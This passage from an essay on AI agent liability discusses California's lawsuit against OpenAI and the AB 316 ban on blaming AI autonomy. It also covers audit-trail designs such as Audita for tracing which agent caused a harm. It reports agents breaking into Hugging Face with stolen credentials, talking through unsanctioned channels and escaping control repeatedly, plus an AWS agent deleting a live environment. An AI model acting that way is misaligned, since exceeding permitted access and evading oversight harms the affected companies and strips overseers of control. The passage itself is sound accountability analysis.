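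Matthias's responsibility gap arises when nobody could have foreseen what a learning machine would do. Probably nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that the agents would choose Hugging Face. But a company that has repeatedly lost control of its agents can foresee losing control again, and it can restrict what they can reach without predicting what they will try. The strength of California's case will depend partly on how many of the 80 incidents happened before July.

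OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him on the steps OpenAI has taken since, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. His claim about other labs makes it harder to argue that OpenAI could not have foreseen the danger, since every lab had identified it. It works better as an argument about reasonable care, because OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. A court could still find that the whole industry should have been more careful before running such tests.

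California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by counting misleading statements to users. The state is also asking for the profits from the alleged violations and for orders to change how OpenAI works, and the orders may matter more than the penalties.

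### AB 316 and the excuse of autonomy

OpenAI has not publicly argued that its agents alone were to blame, and California law would bar that defence in an ordinary claim for damages. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This puts into California statute roughly what Rivers told Air Canada.

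AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI itself, but it does not make anyone automatically liable. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Suppose a company's agent, running on another firm's model, wipes a customer's files. Neither firm can blame the agent, but each can still blame the other. AB 316 therefore rules out the easiest answer to the problem of many hands, but a court must still decide which firm, if either, is liable.

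The Australian law on business names that Justice Kerr cited in *Pintarich* treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own. A legislature can easily write such a rule when one agency runs one program. A rule for a chain of companies would be harder to write, because the legislature would have to specify which company to attribute the AI agent's action to.

### How an audit trail for agents works

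Companies that blame each other need evidence of what their agents did. Du and Chen (2026) argue in *Audita* that ordinary software logs are poor evidence because programmers designed them for finding bugs. These logs cannot prove who wrote an entry, where it belongs in the sequence, or that the record is complete.

Take an invented furniture shop that tells a planning agent to "deal with overdue accounts". The planner asks another supplier's agent for a list of debtors, and a third agent closes the accounts on it. Priya paid last week, but she loses her account and an order she was waiting for. An audit trail that could explain this would need four parts:

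1. **Identity.** Each agent has its own digital key and signs every message with it, so that nobody without the key can send a message in its name. The trail also records which version of which model the agent was running on.
2. **Delegated authority.** The trail records who put the agent to work, what they allowed it to do and who approved this. The shop's manager might have let the third agent suspend accounts but not close them.
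3. **Logged actions.** Each message states what the agent is asking for or doing, what change it expects and which earlier messages it is acting on. The closing agent would have to cite the list that contained Priya's name.
4. **Tamper evidence.** At regular intervals, the system calculates a short code from all the messages in that period and from the previous period's code. Each company keeps a copy. If anyone later changes or removes a message, the codes no longer match.

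The second part is the easiest to neglect. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) recommend recording approvals, exceptions and the reasons for them alongside the technical data, rather than leaving them in emails. Their trail starts well before an agent acts, with the choice of model, the data used to adapt it and the tests it passed before release. An investigator could then find out who had accepted a known weakness, the sort of information missing from METR's records. If an agent works with an engineer's own permissions, as at AWS, it also needs a separate identity, or the log may not show which of them gave a command.

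### From sequence to cause

Even a perfect trail of this kind shows only the sequence of events. It would prove that the closing agent acted after receiving the list. It would not prove that Priya would have kept her account without the list, because the planner might also have told the closing agent to close every account of her type.

Du and Chen's system, Audita, tries to establish the cause in three steps. First, it discards commands that had no effect on the outcome, such as an order to close Priya's account that arrived after it was already closed. Next, it looks for the smallest set of messages whose change would have prevented the harm. Finally, it runs the events again with those messages changed and reports them as a cause only if the harm becomes less likely. Each message in the set gets a grade:

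ρ = 1 / (number of messages changed + number of other messages held fixed for the comparison)

If removing the list would have saved Priya's account, with nothing else held fixed, the list gets a grade of 1/1 = 1. If the list and the planner's order were each enough to close the account, both would have to be removed to save it, and each gets 1/2. The grades are not shares of the blame and need not add up to one. If the account closed only because of two messages together, removing either would have saved it, so each gets 1.

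An agent can also cause an outcome without being at fault. For example, a malicious agent could follow the rule "close an account whenever the billing agent sends a message, and cite that message". The billing agent would be a real cause of every closure. Audita therefore classes an agent as culpable only if the agent also broke a duty that someone had registered for it. Du and Chen intend the result to inform a legal judgment, not replace it.

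Earlier methods mostly have a language model read the log and name a culprit. On one benchmark, the best of them picked the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. In Du and Chen's tests on groups of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was about a third of the standard method's. They also built a set of incidents based on public records of robot accidents and specified who was responsible in each. Audita's results matched those specifications exactly, and it assigned no responsibility for genuine accidents. The language models always named someone, so an organisation that used one as its investigator would be given a culprit even when nobody was at fault.

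These incidents had known answers, though, and Audita's guarantees assume that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals the keys. The Hugging Face break-in would have put all three assumptions in doubt. METR could not run the main model, the agents communicated through channels nobody had set up for that purpose, and they used stolen credentials. A company that rents its model from a supplier usually cannot repeat a run exactly either, so it would get only a statistical estimate of the cause.

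Few organisations have experience with anything like this. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents on auditing AI and found only 58 about how the parts of a system work together. Of these, 65.5 per cent proposed a method without applying an existing one. The search ended in November 2024, so it missed the newest designs, but the results suggest that auditors had little practice when companies began giving agents access to live systems.

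Somebody also has to register the duties before the agent starts work. If AWS had been using Audita in December 2025, the system could have traced the outage to Kiro's command, but it could have found a breach only if someone at AWS had already entered a rule against deleting a live environment without a second person's approval.
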